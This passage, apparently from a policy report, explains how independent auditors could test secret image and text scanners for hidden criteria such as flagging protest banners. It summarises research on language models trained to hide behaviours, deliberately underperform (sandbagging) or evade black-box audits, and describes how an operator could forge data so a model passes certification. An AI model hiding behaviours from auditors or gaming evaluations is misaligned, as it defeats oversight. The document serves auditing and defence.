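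Levy and Robinson, who support scanning on users' devices, acknowledge that critics had found no way to prove which images such a scanner was looking for. Their shared list and the proofs that Scheffler and colleagues propose are meant to help prove this without publishing the list.

British regulators also favour closed lists. In its *Statement* (May 2026), the communications regulator Ofcom recommends that some online services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* calls for hash sets to be secure against unauthorised access and interference. A hash may reveal something about an intimate picture, which is a good reason to withhold the list from the public, but not from an independent auditor.

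Outsiders can check the least when the specification is public but the weights are secret, because they cannot tell whether the weights follow the specification. Cryptographic proofs could let them verify some properties of a secret model. For text, a detailed specification may also help evaders, who can avoid any forbidden phrases it lists.

Delayed release lets everyone check a model, but only after it has been used. If an operator published each model a year after retiring it, a union could discover that the model had flagged its meetings, but the police would already have the names. Evaders would also learn something about the current model if it resembled the old one. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, for example, got similar results from the 2021 and 2023 versions of NeuralHash.

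An operator could give an auditor the model immediately and publish it later, with a log entry to prove that both received the same model. The auditor would then have a reason to be thorough, because anyone could eventually check the published model for problems the auditor had missed.

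## Testing a classifier for criteria outside its declared scope

An auditor who has a copy of a classifier still has to choose what to test it on. The usual test measures accuracy on a mixed set of examples, and it can miss a criterion that is far too broad. Suppose a photo classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent pictures, and one innocent picture in 100,000 shows a certain protest banner. If the operator retrained the classifier to flag every picture of the banner, this error rate would rise only to 0.101%.

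In general, if group i makes up a share qᵢ of innocent pictures and the classifier flags a share fᵢ of that group, the overall false positive rate is

f = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₖfₖ.

A rare group can have fᵢ = 1 and barely change f. A test of narrowness therefore has to measure fᵢ separately for each group, and somebody has to choose which groups to measure.

### A specification that a classifier can fail

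The choice should be in writing before the test begins. A testable specification lists inputs that the classifier must flag, inputs that it must never flag, and a rule for borderline cases. For a classifier that "detects illegal images of children", it might look like this:

| Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Abuse images confirmed by a child-protection body | Flag at least 90% |
| Political material, such as protest banners, party posters and cartoons of ministers | Flag under 1% of each kind |
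| Religious images, such as shrines, services and processions | Flag under 1% of each kind |
| Ordinary photographs of named people, such as journalists and politicians | Flag nobody repeatedly |
| Medical photographs, such as a child's rash | Flag under 1% of each kind |
| Borderline cases, such as bath-time pictures | Flag only if the picture meets the legal definition |

A numerical limit replaces "never" because no finite test can show that a rate is exactly zero. The limit applies separately to each kind of picture, so a good result on party posters cannot make up for a bad one on cartoons. The borderline rule must be clear enough for two people working separately to reach the same answer. If they disagree about a fifth of the bath-time pictures, the auditor cannot fairly count the classifier's answers on those pictures as mistakes.

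The operator should see the specification but not the test pictures. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers who know about the tests can change a model's answers on them without fixing the underlying fault.

A specification covers only what its authors thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges a similar limit in the company's tests of its own models. Nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and the company's fixed test sets track failures it has already identified.

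### Thirty million random pictures

An auditor can look for an undeclared criterion by running the classifier on random pictures. If a share p of all pictures would trigger it, the chance that n random pictures include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which is where the 3/n rule comes from. A criterion triggered by one picture in ten million therefore takes about 30 million random tests to find with 95% confidence. On a service that carries a billion pictures a day, it would flag about 100 a day.

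Existing test sets are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers from language models. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a model that passes all of them could still fail as often as once in 701 tries. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries has a 59% chance of passing every prompt in a set of 520.

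At 1,000 pictures a second, testing a classifier on 30 million pictures would take a little over eight hours. Spotting the hidden criterion in the results is harder. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent pictures would flag 30,000 by mistake and, on average, only three because of the hidden criterion. Somebody would have to notice those three protest banners among the mistakes. The test pictures also have to be recent, because an archive collected last year contains no banners from last week's protest.

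*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop random testing. The tester records each kind of failure and stops once there is a low enough upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a new kind. This would suit an auditor who does not know in advance what to look for, but the guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

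*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs on 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how often a behaviour will occur, even if it did not appear in the test. An auditor might similarly use the scores of innocent pictures to estimate how many would exceed the threshold by accident. This works best if the number of pictures falls smoothly as the score rises. A classifier trained to detect a banner might score every picture of it at 0.95 and similar crowd scenes without it at 0.1, and the auditor could not tell from the crowd scenes' scores that the classifier detects the banner.

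Searching for a rare failure can work better than waiting for one to appear in random tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that a method based on searching for inputs that trigger a rare output estimated its probability better than random sampling did. They used small language models and an exact mathematical description of the possible inputs, which nobody has for family photographs.

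### Testing a suspicion

An auditor who already suspects that the classifier flags the protest banner needs to test about 300 pictures of it instead of 30 million random ones. If the classifier flags none of the 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 1% of such pictures.

The auditor can test many suspected kinds of picture. With 1,000 kinds, 300 pictures of each would be too few, because each kind with a rate above 1% would have up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. To be 95% sure that no such kind passes, the auditor needs ln(1,000/0.05)/0.01, or about 1,000 pictures of each kind. The total is about a million pictures, a thirtieth of the number in the random test.

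It is easier to test whether a classifier targets named people. An auditor could run it on 100,000 pictures, ten each of 10,000 politicians, journalists and activists. A scanner built like the dual-purpose hashes of Jain and colleagues would flag about seven of its target's ten photographs. If the scanner also wrongly flagged 0.3% of pictures at random, it would almost never wrongly flag the same person three times, so the auditor could investigate anyone with three or more flags. The test would not reveal whether the scanner targeted a private citizen who was not among the 10,000.

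Testers who know roughly what to look for may still miss it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that fixed sets of test questions detected nothing in language models that secretly favoured one politician until the auditors knew which politician, and detected little even then. A photo classifier's criterion could also combine several features. If it flagged the banner only in pictures taken at night, it would flag none of 300 daytime pictures of the banner.

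### Changing one thing at a time

If two inputs differ in only one feature, a difference in the classifier's results suggests that the feature caused it. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the classic example, a pair of résumés that are identical except for the names at the top. It extends the idea to images, for example by testing a smile classifier on generated versions of a face that differ in gender. To test a scanner, an auditor could take a photograph of a crowd with a protest banner and make a copy in which the banner is blank. A second copy with a football club's banner would show whether the editing itself had changed the score.

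An auditor needs far fewer photographs when they come in pairs that differ only in the feature being tested, because the rest of the scene stays the same. Suppose scores vary between photographs with a standard deviation σ of 0.2, and a protest banner raises the score by δ = 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by comparing unrelated photographs, an auditor needs roughly 16(σ/δ)² of each kind, about 250 with the banner and 250 without. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05, about ten pairs are enough.

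This saving depends on seeing the scores. If the auditor sees only yes or no and the threshold is 0.70, a banner that raises scores by 0.05 changes the answer only for pictures that scored between 0.65 and 0.70 without it. The auditor also has to suspect the banner to think of editing it.

### Comparison with a second model

An auditor with no particular suspicion can compare the operator's classifier with an independently trained model that has the same declared scope. The auditor runs both on the same pictures and reviews only those that the operator's classifier flags and the other model doesn't. If the second model also made 90% of the classifier's mistakes in the test of 30 million pictures, about 3,000 mistakes would remain, including the three banners. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about eight hours instead of 83, though the auditor would still need all 30 million pictures.

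The second model must be trained on different data by people who do not share the first operator's aims. If both models were trained on the same collection of illegal pictures, they might both flag unmade beds, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

Researchers have tried similar comparisons on language models, with mixed results. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting hidden aims in two models, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert, and comparing their internal activity with that of reference models. The method ranked the planted feature first in all six runs, but the researchers used prompts that already triggered the behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that two methods of comparing a modified model with the original failed to detect that it had learned to assume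 its user was a woman. They showed only that its answers had become shorter and worse.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) cautions that comparing a model before and after later training cannot show whether someone installed a behaviour or it arose as a side effect. A criterion that includes protest banners is too broad in either case, but a regulator would want to know the cause before deciding whether to order a repair or start a fraud investigation.

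### What each level of access adds

How much an auditor can do depends on what the operator hands over.

| Access | What the auditor can add | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | Random and targeted tests | Effects too small to change an answer, and anything the auditor does not try |
| Scores | Paired tests with few pictures | Features that the auditor does not think to vary |
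| Weights | Searches for pictures that raise the score, study of the model's internal activity, experimental retraining | Criteria that nobody recognises, and backdoors designed to be undetectable |
| Training data and labelling rules | A search for the source of a fault, such as banners labelled "illegal" | Tampering that leaves no trace in the data |

An audit requires at least access to the system's answers, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Auditors can query a system to gather evidence about it without understanding how it works. Even an accurate description of the training data from the operator might not reveal what the finished model does.

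Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for an audit. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. They also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. For instance, an operator could put a filter after the classifier that removes embarrassing flags during the audit, and an auditor who saw only the final answers could not tell.

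An auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to a picture would raise its score, and make such changes repeatedly to look for what the classifier responds to. Access to the training data makes it easier to choose useful tests. For example, if the data included protest photographs labelled "illegal", the auditor could start by testing the classifier on other protest photographs.

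Companies have an interest in arguing for less access. In 2021, when lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They describe a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. This would suit a scanner whose operator worries about leaks, provided the auditor can check that the model on the machine matches the hash in the public log.

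### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditors by planting a hidden behaviour in a model for them to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 language models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to disclose it. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

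With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best query tools, although they helped with some models. Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. It averaged 22.2% across all tools on the hardest group of models.

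One of the behaviours resembles an undeclared criterion. The models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. It succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. This method cannot work on a photo classifier that returns only a score.

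The agent knew that every model was hiding something. In a real audit, the classifier may be hiding nothing, so an auditor can also make a false accusation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five language models, two of which performed below their true ability in some tests. The other three did not, but they had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models, using queries and the models' internal activity.

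The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were deliberately underperforming and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

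Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. A classifier also has a simpler job than a chatbot, so its faults may be easier to describe. But the auditors in these experiments had far more to work with than a yes-or-no answer, and they still often failed.

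### Looking inside the classifier

Interpretability tools are designed to show what a model's internal numbers represent. An auditor would like to use them to find the part of a classifier that responds to protest banners, without needing a picture of one. For language models, recent tools come closer to making this possible than earlier tools did.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One part writes a description, and another is trained to reconstruct the activity from it. The two parts train together, so the description has to contain enough information for the reconstruction. AI auditors with the tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. However,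 the descriptions sometimes contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, but also found that training the tool for longer could make it worse at some auditing tasks (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*).

Other methods work on the weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, before and after further training. The changes helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a small part of a model to show a suspected behaviour. Models that already have the behaviour learn it in fewer steps than other models. An auditor could try training a classifier to flag protest banners and see whether it learned suspiciously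 fast, but would again have to think of testing for banners in the first place.

None of these tools can rule out an undeclared criterion. If a tool finds what looks like a banner detector, the auditor can confirm it with pictures of banners, but a tool that finds nothing may have missed the detector. These results come from work on language models and may not carry over to a photo scanner.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is a worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve, so better ways to inspect their internal activity are needed more urgently. A regulator could use such tools to form suspicions about a classifier,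 but should still test it even if an interpretability report finds no problems.

### Who would run the tests

Neither the operator nor the police force that receives the flags should choose the auditor. A regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the operator for the work. The auditor would need the right to publish failures and to repeat the tests without notice. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used, because "passed an independent audit" could otherwise describe a test of 500 queries or a year spent studying the model's weights.

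If the operator keeps the classifier secret, churches, unions, newspapers and patients' groups cannot test it themselves, but each could give the auditor a set of pictures. The auditor would run the classifier on all of them and report the results for each group, without showing the operator the pictures.

Most tests of narrowness can use lawful images, such as pictures of protest banners, shrines and journalists. Illegal images are needed to check that the classifier catches its target, to settle some borderline cases and perhaps to train a second model. In Britain, it is an offence to make, share or possess such images, and the law treats a realistic computer-generated picture like a photograph, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, so using realistic synthetic images would not avoid the offence. An auditor should have explicit legal authority before handling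 either kind.

It would often be simpler to run the classifier where the images are held. A child-protection body that may lawfully hold them could run the tests on its own computers and send the auditor only the scores. The auditor would have to trust that body's labels, so a second body in another country should repeat the test on its own collection. With patients' consent, hospitals could test the classifier in the same way on medical photographs, such as pictures of a child's rash, without sending them elsewhere.

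## Zero-knowledge certificates for secret classifiers

An operator that refuses to hand over its classifier may still let an auditor submit pictures and read the answers. But the auditor cannot tell whether those answers come from the model that will later scan the public's photographs. The operator can prove that they do by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let it prove facts about a model without revealing the model.

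### From commitment to flag

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe the usual procedure with the example of an insurance company that wants to keep its claims model secret. For a photo classifier it would work like this:

1. **Commit.** The operator publishes a commitment to its weights and threshold.
2. **Certify.** An auditor supplies test pictures. The operator proves that the committed model meets a standard on them, such as flagging under 0.1% of the innocent ones.
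3. **Prove each answer.** As in the scheme of Kroll and colleagues, the operator proves that each answer came from the committed model. If it switched models after the audit, it could not do this.

The proof can hide the picture as well as the weights. But many systems reveal the model's architecture (the number and type of its layers), according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026).

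To make such a proof, software first rewrites the model as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, usually modulo a large prime. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a method called sumcheck proves such a sum without the checker having to add it up. In each round the checker sends a random number, and the operator's reply halves the number of terms still in question, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. An operator that starts with a false total has to keep giving false replies, and because the checker's numbers are random, the checker will almost certainly catch one of them. For steps that are not sums, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

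### Passing an audit by memorising it

The proof in the certification step covers particular test pictures, so an operator that sees them before committing to a model can build one that behaves well on those pictures and badly on others. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) warns that secret models could deceive auditors by behaving differently during audits, much as Volkswagen's software behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road.

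Luck and colleagues show how the insurance company could do it. The company saves money by denying claims, and its model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of tests on their features. The company starts with every case in the audit data, labelled with its correct answer, and adds slightly altered copies labelled "deny", two for each feature of the case. With 1,000 cases and 20 features, that makes 40,000 forged examples. A tree trained in the ordinary way on the audit cases and the forged examples gets every audit case right and denies practically everything else.

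In experiments, the researchers labelled the altered copies with the wrong answer instead of "deny", to make the model as inaccurate as possible. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source, where random guessing would score about 50%. A similar attack produced models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit data but decided almost entirely by sex on other data. The attacks also worked when the company had seen only part of the audit data.

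A proof of honest training would not expose this, because the company ran the standard algorithm and forged only the data. Comparing the training data with the audit data may not help either. The researchers proved that an attacker can add copies of the audit cases until a common statistical test detects no difference between the two sets. Their proofs cover decision trees, and their evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

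They then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three were vulnerable as designed, and the other three were vulnerable if the auditor used a public dataset, which their designers had envisaged. The cryptography in these schemes correctly proves how a model did on the audit data, but an auditor wants to know how the model will treat everyone else. An operator that obtained an auditor's 300 pictures of protest banners could likewise train a classifier to ignore those pictures and flag all other protest banners.

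### Drawing the test data after the commitment

The fix is for the operator to commit to its model before the auditor draws the test data at random. The operator can then no longer fit the model to the test, however it trained the model or forged its data. An entry in a public log could later prove that the commitment came first.

Luck and colleagues also define what a certificate should guarantee. Let ℓ be the model's true error rate on the whole source of data, t the highest acceptable rate, and δ a margin for sampling error. The auditor draws n examples and accepts the model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ. The certificate then has four properties:

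- **Completeness:** a model with ℓ ≤ t almost always passes.
- **Relaxed soundness:** a model with ℓ > t + 2δ almost always fails, even if the operator cheats.
- **Binding:** the operator cannot change the model after committing to it.
- **Zero knowledge:** the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the model passed.

A model with an error rate between t and t + 2δ may pass or fail. The chance of failing a good model, or of passing a bad one, is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). With 10,000 examples and δ equal to two percentage points, this chance is less than one in 1,000.

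A margin of two points is small for an insurance model but very large for a scanner. If the limit on false flags were 0.1%, the certificate would guarantee only that the true rate was no higher than 4.1%. A calculation suited to rare events gives a better test. The auditor could draw 60,000 innocent pictures and accept the classifier if it flagged at most 86 of them. This test would pass a classifier with a true rate of 0.1% and fail one with a rate of 0.2%, again with less than one chance in 1,000 of a mistake in either case.

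The auditor can use each test set only once, because the operator normally sees the data to make the proof. Every new version of the model needs new test data, and although fresh innocent photographs are easy to find, newly discovered abuse images are scarce. Luck and colleagues suggest keeping the data hidden with secure computation, or checking the model continuously on users' own data.

The auditor should also limit retries. If a bad model has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing, an operator that submits 700 bad models has about an even chance of getting at least one certified.

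The guarantee also covers only the source that the auditor drew from, which may differ from the encrypted photographs on people's phones.

### Proving how a model was trained

A certificate can cover how a model was trained as well as how it behaves. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that does this in two stages. In the first, the developer commits to its training examples and their labels. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses them, so the developer cannot choose a convenient one. The developer then proves that it carried out each training step correctly and publishes a commitment to the finished weights. In the second stage, anyone can propose an audit question, written as a function of the data and weights. If the developer agrees to answer, it publishes the result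 with a proof that it used the data and weights it had committed to.

The researchers tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, and on a small film recommender. Proving one training step on one picture took 47.5 to 328 seconds for the full-sized classifier, depending on numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proving a whole training run could cost as little as $282 for a model within 1% of ordinary accuracy.

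The audits varied widely in cost. Checking whether the recommender had pushed a film down its rankings cost $0.42 for a rough answer and $10.59 for a more precise one. Measuring how a change to the training would have altered the recommendations cost $8,456, because it required proving the training twice. Checking that none of 1,020 training pictures resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108.

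A political party could use the copyright check to confirm that its posters were not in a scanner's training data. The scanner might still flag them if they resembled something else that the developer had labelled illegal. Being left out may even harm some groups, such as nurses who photograph wounds, because a classifier trained without such photographs labelled "innocent" may be more likely to flag their pictures.

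Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. A developer could label 10,000 protest photographs "illegal", commit to them, and truthfully prove that it trained on them correctly. An auditor who suspected this could ask how many pictures labelled "illegal" resemble a protest banner.

Proving the training of a language model takes far more computation. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to the model takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take one graphics processor 34 to 69 hours, and training a model from scratch takes vastly more computation than that.

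In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by proving the outcome of training instead of the training itself, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word or how its results differ between two groups. The developer then commits to the model before the auditor chooses the texts, which is the order Luck and colleagues recommend. Because the developer proves only the model's score on those texts, the amount of computation does not depend on how long the training took.

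For a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. Generating separate proofs for 10,000 test texts would take one graphics processor about five to seven days, even for the smaller models. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origins.

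### The cost of one decision

Proofs of single answers have become much faster to produce. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 400 billion weights. A request of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about nine seconds of processor time. The proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

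FlashProve would suit a text classifier that reads a message and answers "yes" or "no", though it was not designed for surveillance. By default it proves only one token of output (Solberg, 2026), and a yes/no answer needs only one. Solberg's system, Sable, proves whole replies and handles longer texts but does not hide the weights. The table compares these systems, which ran on different hardware.

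| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | One training step on one picture | 3.5 million | 47.5–328 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | A prompt and reply of 4,096 tokens in total | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | No |
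| FlashProve | One token of output after up to 1,024 tokens | 400 billion | About 9 seconds | Yes |

Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices for computing time. Each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. A scanner that raised a million flags a day, each with its own proof, would produce that many in half an hour.

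Proving every decision would still take too much compute for a messaging service. With FlashProve, a billion full-length messages a day would require about 108,000 H100s. If the service proved only its flags and flagged one message in 1,000, it would need about 108. Proving only the flags would protect people from an unapproved model, provided that courts and police rejected flags without a valid proof. It would not stop the operator from quietly discarding flags on its friends' messages. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly conclude that full zero-knowledge auditing suits on-demand audits, and that methods that need less compute may be enough for a constant stream of queries.

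Checking only parts of the computation can save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that checks random samples and accepts small deviations. With its default settings, an operator could replace just under half of the words in every response and still pass. The system is meant to catch companies that secretly run a cheaper model, which would change most of the computation. It is a poor fit for a classifier that writes 200 words of reasoning and then a verdict, because changing "no" to "yes" alters only one word.

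FlashProve and Sable also prove an integer version of the model, since ordinary models use rounded decimals that are awkward to prove. The integer version sometimes disagrees with the original. For one model, Sable's version chose the same next token in 86.3% of cases. An operator should therefore have the integer version audited and use it on the public. Otherwise, an input near the threshold could get a different answer from the one the proof covers.

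These timings apply when whoever makes the proof can see both the model and the input. In an encrypted query, the company holding the messages may not see the agency's model, and the agency may not see the messages. They would have to produce the proof together by secure computation, which would take more computation.

### Which claims about scope an operator can prove

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs as evidence for well-defined computational statements, which an auditor must then weigh against the law. Some claims about a scanner's scope are easier to turn into such statements than others.

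| Claim | Can the operator prove it? |
|---|---|
| Every flag came from the approved model | Yes |
| The model wrongly flags under 0.2% of innocent pictures from a named source | Yes, with a small chance of error, if the auditor draws the pictures after the commitment |
| It flags under 1% of each listed kind of lawful picture | Yes, with enough fresh pictures of each kind |
| It does not flag this newspaper photograph | Yes, with a single proof |
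| No training picture resembles these posters | Yes, once both sides agree on a measure of resemblance |
| No small change to this picture would cause a flag | Yes, but so far only for small networks |
| It looks for nothing except illegal images | Not in that form |

The claim about small changes covers every picture within a defined range, while the claims about error rates cover a sample. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that cover a whole range. A proof took about 45 seconds for a network that reads handwritten digits and has three layers of 20 units. The range must be defined mathematically, for example as all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. Nobody can define "all photographs of protest banners" in that way.

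The claim that a classifier "looks for nothing else" has the same problem. It means that the classifier answers "no" for every picture outside the declared scope. To prove that, the operator would need an exact formula for which pictures are in scope, and anyone who had that formula could use it in place of the classifier. A regulator can instead define the claim as something checkable, such as a limit on how often the classifier flags each of 200 kinds of lawful picture. The operator can prove that the classifier meets those limits, but it could still flag lawful pictures of other kinds.

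### A criterion aimed at one person

Certificates based on average error rates are almost useless against a classifier that targets an individual. Suppose a scanner flags every picture of a certain politician, who appears in one in ten million innocent pictures. The test with 60,000 pictures has about a 0.6% chance of including a picture of the politician. If it did include one, that picture would probably add only one flag, and the test allows 86 flags.

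Drawing fresh data does not help, because nothing in the certificate is false. The scanner really does meet its limit.

An auditor could ask for a proof about the worst result for any person instead of the average. The test with ten photographs of each of 10,000 public figures would work for this. The operator would commit to its model and then prove that none of these people had three or more photographs flagged. This would cost about $10,000 at ZkAudit's price of 10 cents a picture. However, the operator would learn whom the auditor had checked and could target someone else with its next version.

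People not on the list could request a certificate for ten photographs of themselves, at a cost of about a dollar. The operator might accept only plain portraits, to keep abusers from using these requests to probe the scanner. Certificates for plain portraits would not reveal a model that flagged someone only when they stood beside a protest banner.

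## Designs that limit the function and its consequences

A certificate tests a broad classifier without narrowing it. An operator could instead use a function that cannot flag much beyond its target, or keep the classifier and restrict what happens after it flags something.

### Exact and certified matching

The narrowest function compares a picture's cryptographic hash with a list, so in practice it flags only the listed files. A service that compared a billion pictures a day with a million entries for a thousand years would have less than one chance in 10^50 of a single accidental match. Thomas and colleagues chose such hashes for their blocklist partly because nobody can forge a match. If several child-protection bodies have certified the list, outsiders have good reason to believe that the criterion is narrow. But exact matching catches only people who pass on a file without altering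 it.

Perceptual hashes also catch edited copies, but nobody can list the other pictures they match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found different faces with identical NeuralHash values after computing about 65,000 hashes. In theory, finding such a match should take about 280 trillion hashes of that length.

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to prove limits on which pictures can match. They trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ. The training penalised a network if a small change to a picture could change its hash too much, or if two different pictures could have similar hashes. A verifier then passed ranges of numbers, rather than single numbers, through the network. Suppose an input can be anything from −1 to 2. Doubling it gives −2 to 4, a unit that blocks negative values leaves 0 to 4, and multiplying by 3 and then by 4 gives 0 to 48. An attacker therefore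 cannot find an input in that range that produces more than 48.

The researchers used this approach for two kinds of certificate. A no-evasion certificate shows that a picture still matches its original after any change of up to 8 brightness levels (out of 255) per pixel. All the test photographs passed. A no-collision certificate limits what a match can include. It works backwards from two different hashes and shows that no picture could produce both. The certification rate was about 95%, but only for small images of handwritten digits and a network with four layers. The verifier could not handle the larger network used for photographs.

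The certified hash seemed to lose little accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.98 at telling edited copies of a photograph from different photographs, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA. In a separate test with explicit images, training for changes of 8 levels instead of 1 lowered the score only from 0.914 to 0.911. But when Yang and colleagues allowed larger changes, 19% of deliberate attempts to make two different photographs match still succeeded.

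Later tests found that certified hashes can wrongly match unrelated images. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated photographs, counting a pair as a match if its two hashes differed by no more than 20%. The certified version of PDQ matched every pair and the certified version of PhotoDNA matched 5.9%, while six uncertified hashes matched almost none. A hash that matches everything would get a perfect no-evasion certificate, because no edit could prevent a match.

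Jiang, Sun and colleagues found a likely reason in *RD-PHash*. Each bit of the certified PDQ hash carried only 0.43 to 0.50 bits of information, compared with 1.00 for ordinary PDQ. The hashes of two unrelated pictures would then differ in roughly 16% to 25% of their bits instead of half. The two teams share members and promote rival defences, and Yang and colleagues had tested their PDQ version only on images of digits. Even so, a regulator who wants a narrow criterion should insist on a no-collision certificate for photographs.

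### Rules that a person can read

Some small models are simple enough to read. Suppose a scam filter gives a message three points for a link to a website less than a month old, two for a request for money, two for a sender who is not a contact, and one for urging haste. It flags messages with six points or more. The four features make 16 combinations, four of which reach six points, so an inspector could check every combination in minutes.

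One of the four does not involve money. The filter flags a message if a stranger urgently shares a link to a new website, which is how a protest organiser might announce tomorrow's march. Raising the threshold to seven would fix this, but the filter would then miss a scammer who has taken over a friend's account and urgently asks for money through a new website. The inspector can see both effects without testing any messages. Scammers who read the rule can also see that they should use an older website.

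The features have to be readable too. The grooming detector described earlier also adds up weighted numbers, but nobody can say what its 768 inputs mean. A photo scanner could use a readable rule about how many people received a file, but a feature such as "shows a naked child" would need another trained classifier.

### Two models that must agree

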